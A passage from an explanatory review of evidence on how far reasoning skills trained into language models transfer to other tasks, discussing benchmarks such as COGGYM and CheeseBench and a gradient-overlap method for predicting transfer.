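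Those tests differ in difficulty, so comparing models is more informative than ranking the scores against each other. Another model in Anthropic's table came within about two points of Fable 5.2 at operating a computer but did only about half as well on the freelance projects. Success also varies a lot within one line of work. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) reported success rates from 79% to 25% on different kinds of research tasks.

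A rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year is large, but we can't tell how much of it is due to transfer. Success at freelance work would be strong evidence of far transfer if developers had trained their models only on mathematics and programming, but near transfer would be enough to explain it if they had trained them on thousands of similar projects. Developers also changed the models' size, tools and amount of training during the same year. To separate these causes, someone would have to leave a whole kind of work out of the training, confirm that it was missing, and test the model on it. Uneven scores across tasks don't show that a system lacks general ability, because a general system would also do better on easy tasks than on hard ones.

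Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *COGGYM*, tested 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026 on 258 psychology experiments about everyday reasoning, such as judging who is to blame for an accident. Developers have less reason to train for this kind of reasoning. The best model's average answers accounted for 59% of the variation in people's average answers to text questions and 43% for videos. The average answers of one half of the human participants accounted for over 90% of the variation in the other half's. Newer models did better, but they improved much more slowly than on mathematics and programming tests. Many of the questions have no correct answer, so a low score means that a model answers differently from people, not that it reasons badly. Still, if training on checkable problems improved everything at the same rate, we would expect a smaller gap between these rates of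 improvement.

### Language models on tests made for animals

Some researchers give AI systems the kinds of tests used on animals. The Animal-AI Testbed, from 2020, put AI agents in a simulated physical world with tasks from animal cognition research. *CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) adapted nine classic rodent experiments for language models, including several mazes and a chamber with levers. The model receives a map made of text characters and can move forward, turn or stay. The instructions include general advice, such as paying attention to rewards, but don't reveal the goal of any task. The model has to learn in context, with the help of notes of up to 500 characters.

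Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded 86.7% of the time on average, compared with roughly 78.9% for rodents and 38.0% for random moves. The best openly available model reached 68.0%. The models differed most in an eight-arm maze with food in four of the arms, which requires remembering which arms have already been visited. Rodents succeed in this maze about 70% of the time. Opus 4.7 succeeded every time, while no openly available model got above 10%.

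The strongest models did badly on one of the simplest tasks, in which the animal has to move to another compartment when a signal warns of a shock. Most of them succeeded 10–40% of the time. An openly available Qwen model reached 95%, and a simple learning program that scored zero in every maze got 100%. Bugaud suggests that the strong models act too cautiously at first and run out of time. With so few trials, this explanation is hard to check.

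The comparison with rodents is very rough. Bugaud estimated the rodent figures from published learning curves, and no rodent did these versions of the tasks. In the water maze, a real rodent must find a platform hidden under the surface, but the text map shows the platform as a symbol. Each model's headline score also uses its best result on each task across three ways of drawing the map, usually with ten trials each. A model that succeeded half the time with every kind of map would score about 63% under that rule. Using only one kind of map lowers the scores by 5 to 15 points, which would put Opus 4.7 close to the rodent figure instead of clearly above it.

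Pretraining is a problem here as well. The models' training data probably includes a great deal about rats in mazes, and recognising the experiment would give them a large advantage over rats. The results show that a strong model can work out an unexplained task from rewards alone, at least when the task comes as text. But one model's success rate ranged from 20% to 57% depending on details of the format, such as how many moves it had to choose at once.

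### What predicts transfer

A skill transfers most reliably when the new task uses steps the model has just practised, or when pretraining already covers the new subject. Skills learned through reinforcement learning carried over when card values changed, and backtracking learned in a number game helped with programming. Transfer is weakest for subjects that pretraining seems to have covered lightly, such as logic puzzles and some kinds of simulation. How similar two subjects seem to people is a poor guide to transfer, since training on mathematics did little for logic.

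Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, looked for a better guide in the training process itself. With the same amount of training, practice on tables raised a model's simulation score by 14.6 points, while practice on mathematics raised it by only 5.0. To explain such differences, they compared the subjects' gradients, the directions in which errors on each would rise fastest. If $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the gradients for subjects A and B, then a small step of gradient descent, of size $\eta$, on subject A changes the errors on subject B by about

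$$-\eta\,(g_A\cdot g_B)$$

When the gradients for tasks A and B point in similar directions, their dot product is positive, and training on A also reduces errors on B. Training on A has no effect on B when the gradients are at right angles, and it increases errors on B when they point in opposite directions.

Yang, Liu and colleagues used this overlap to decide which of six subjects a model should practise next. Their method scored up to 2.8 points higher on average than one that considered only how quickly the model was learning each subject. This is fairly good evidence that the overlap tracks real transfer, although the formula strictly holds only for a very small step. The formula also requires examples from both subjects, so it can't predict how a model will do on a kind of task nobody has thought of. Mathematics, the subject that developers of such training rely on most, was among the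 least useful to the others.

The argument for broad transfer depends most on whether *varied* training makes a model better at new kinds of task, but few studies test this directly. Cheng, Hao and colleagues come close. They trained two models on all six of their subjects and compared them with other teams' models, which had been trained mainly on mathematics or science. They used two tests from outside the six subjects, one of following instructions and one of mixed tasks. The smaller varied model scored 35.8% on instructions and 18.6% on the mixed test, slightly below the best of the narrower models, at 39.6% and 19.8%. The larger one tied on instructions, at about 55%, and scored higher on the mixed test, at 34.3% against 28.8%. Variety may therefore help more in larger models, but the mixed test includes some mathematics and programming, and the teams' training also differed in other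 ways.
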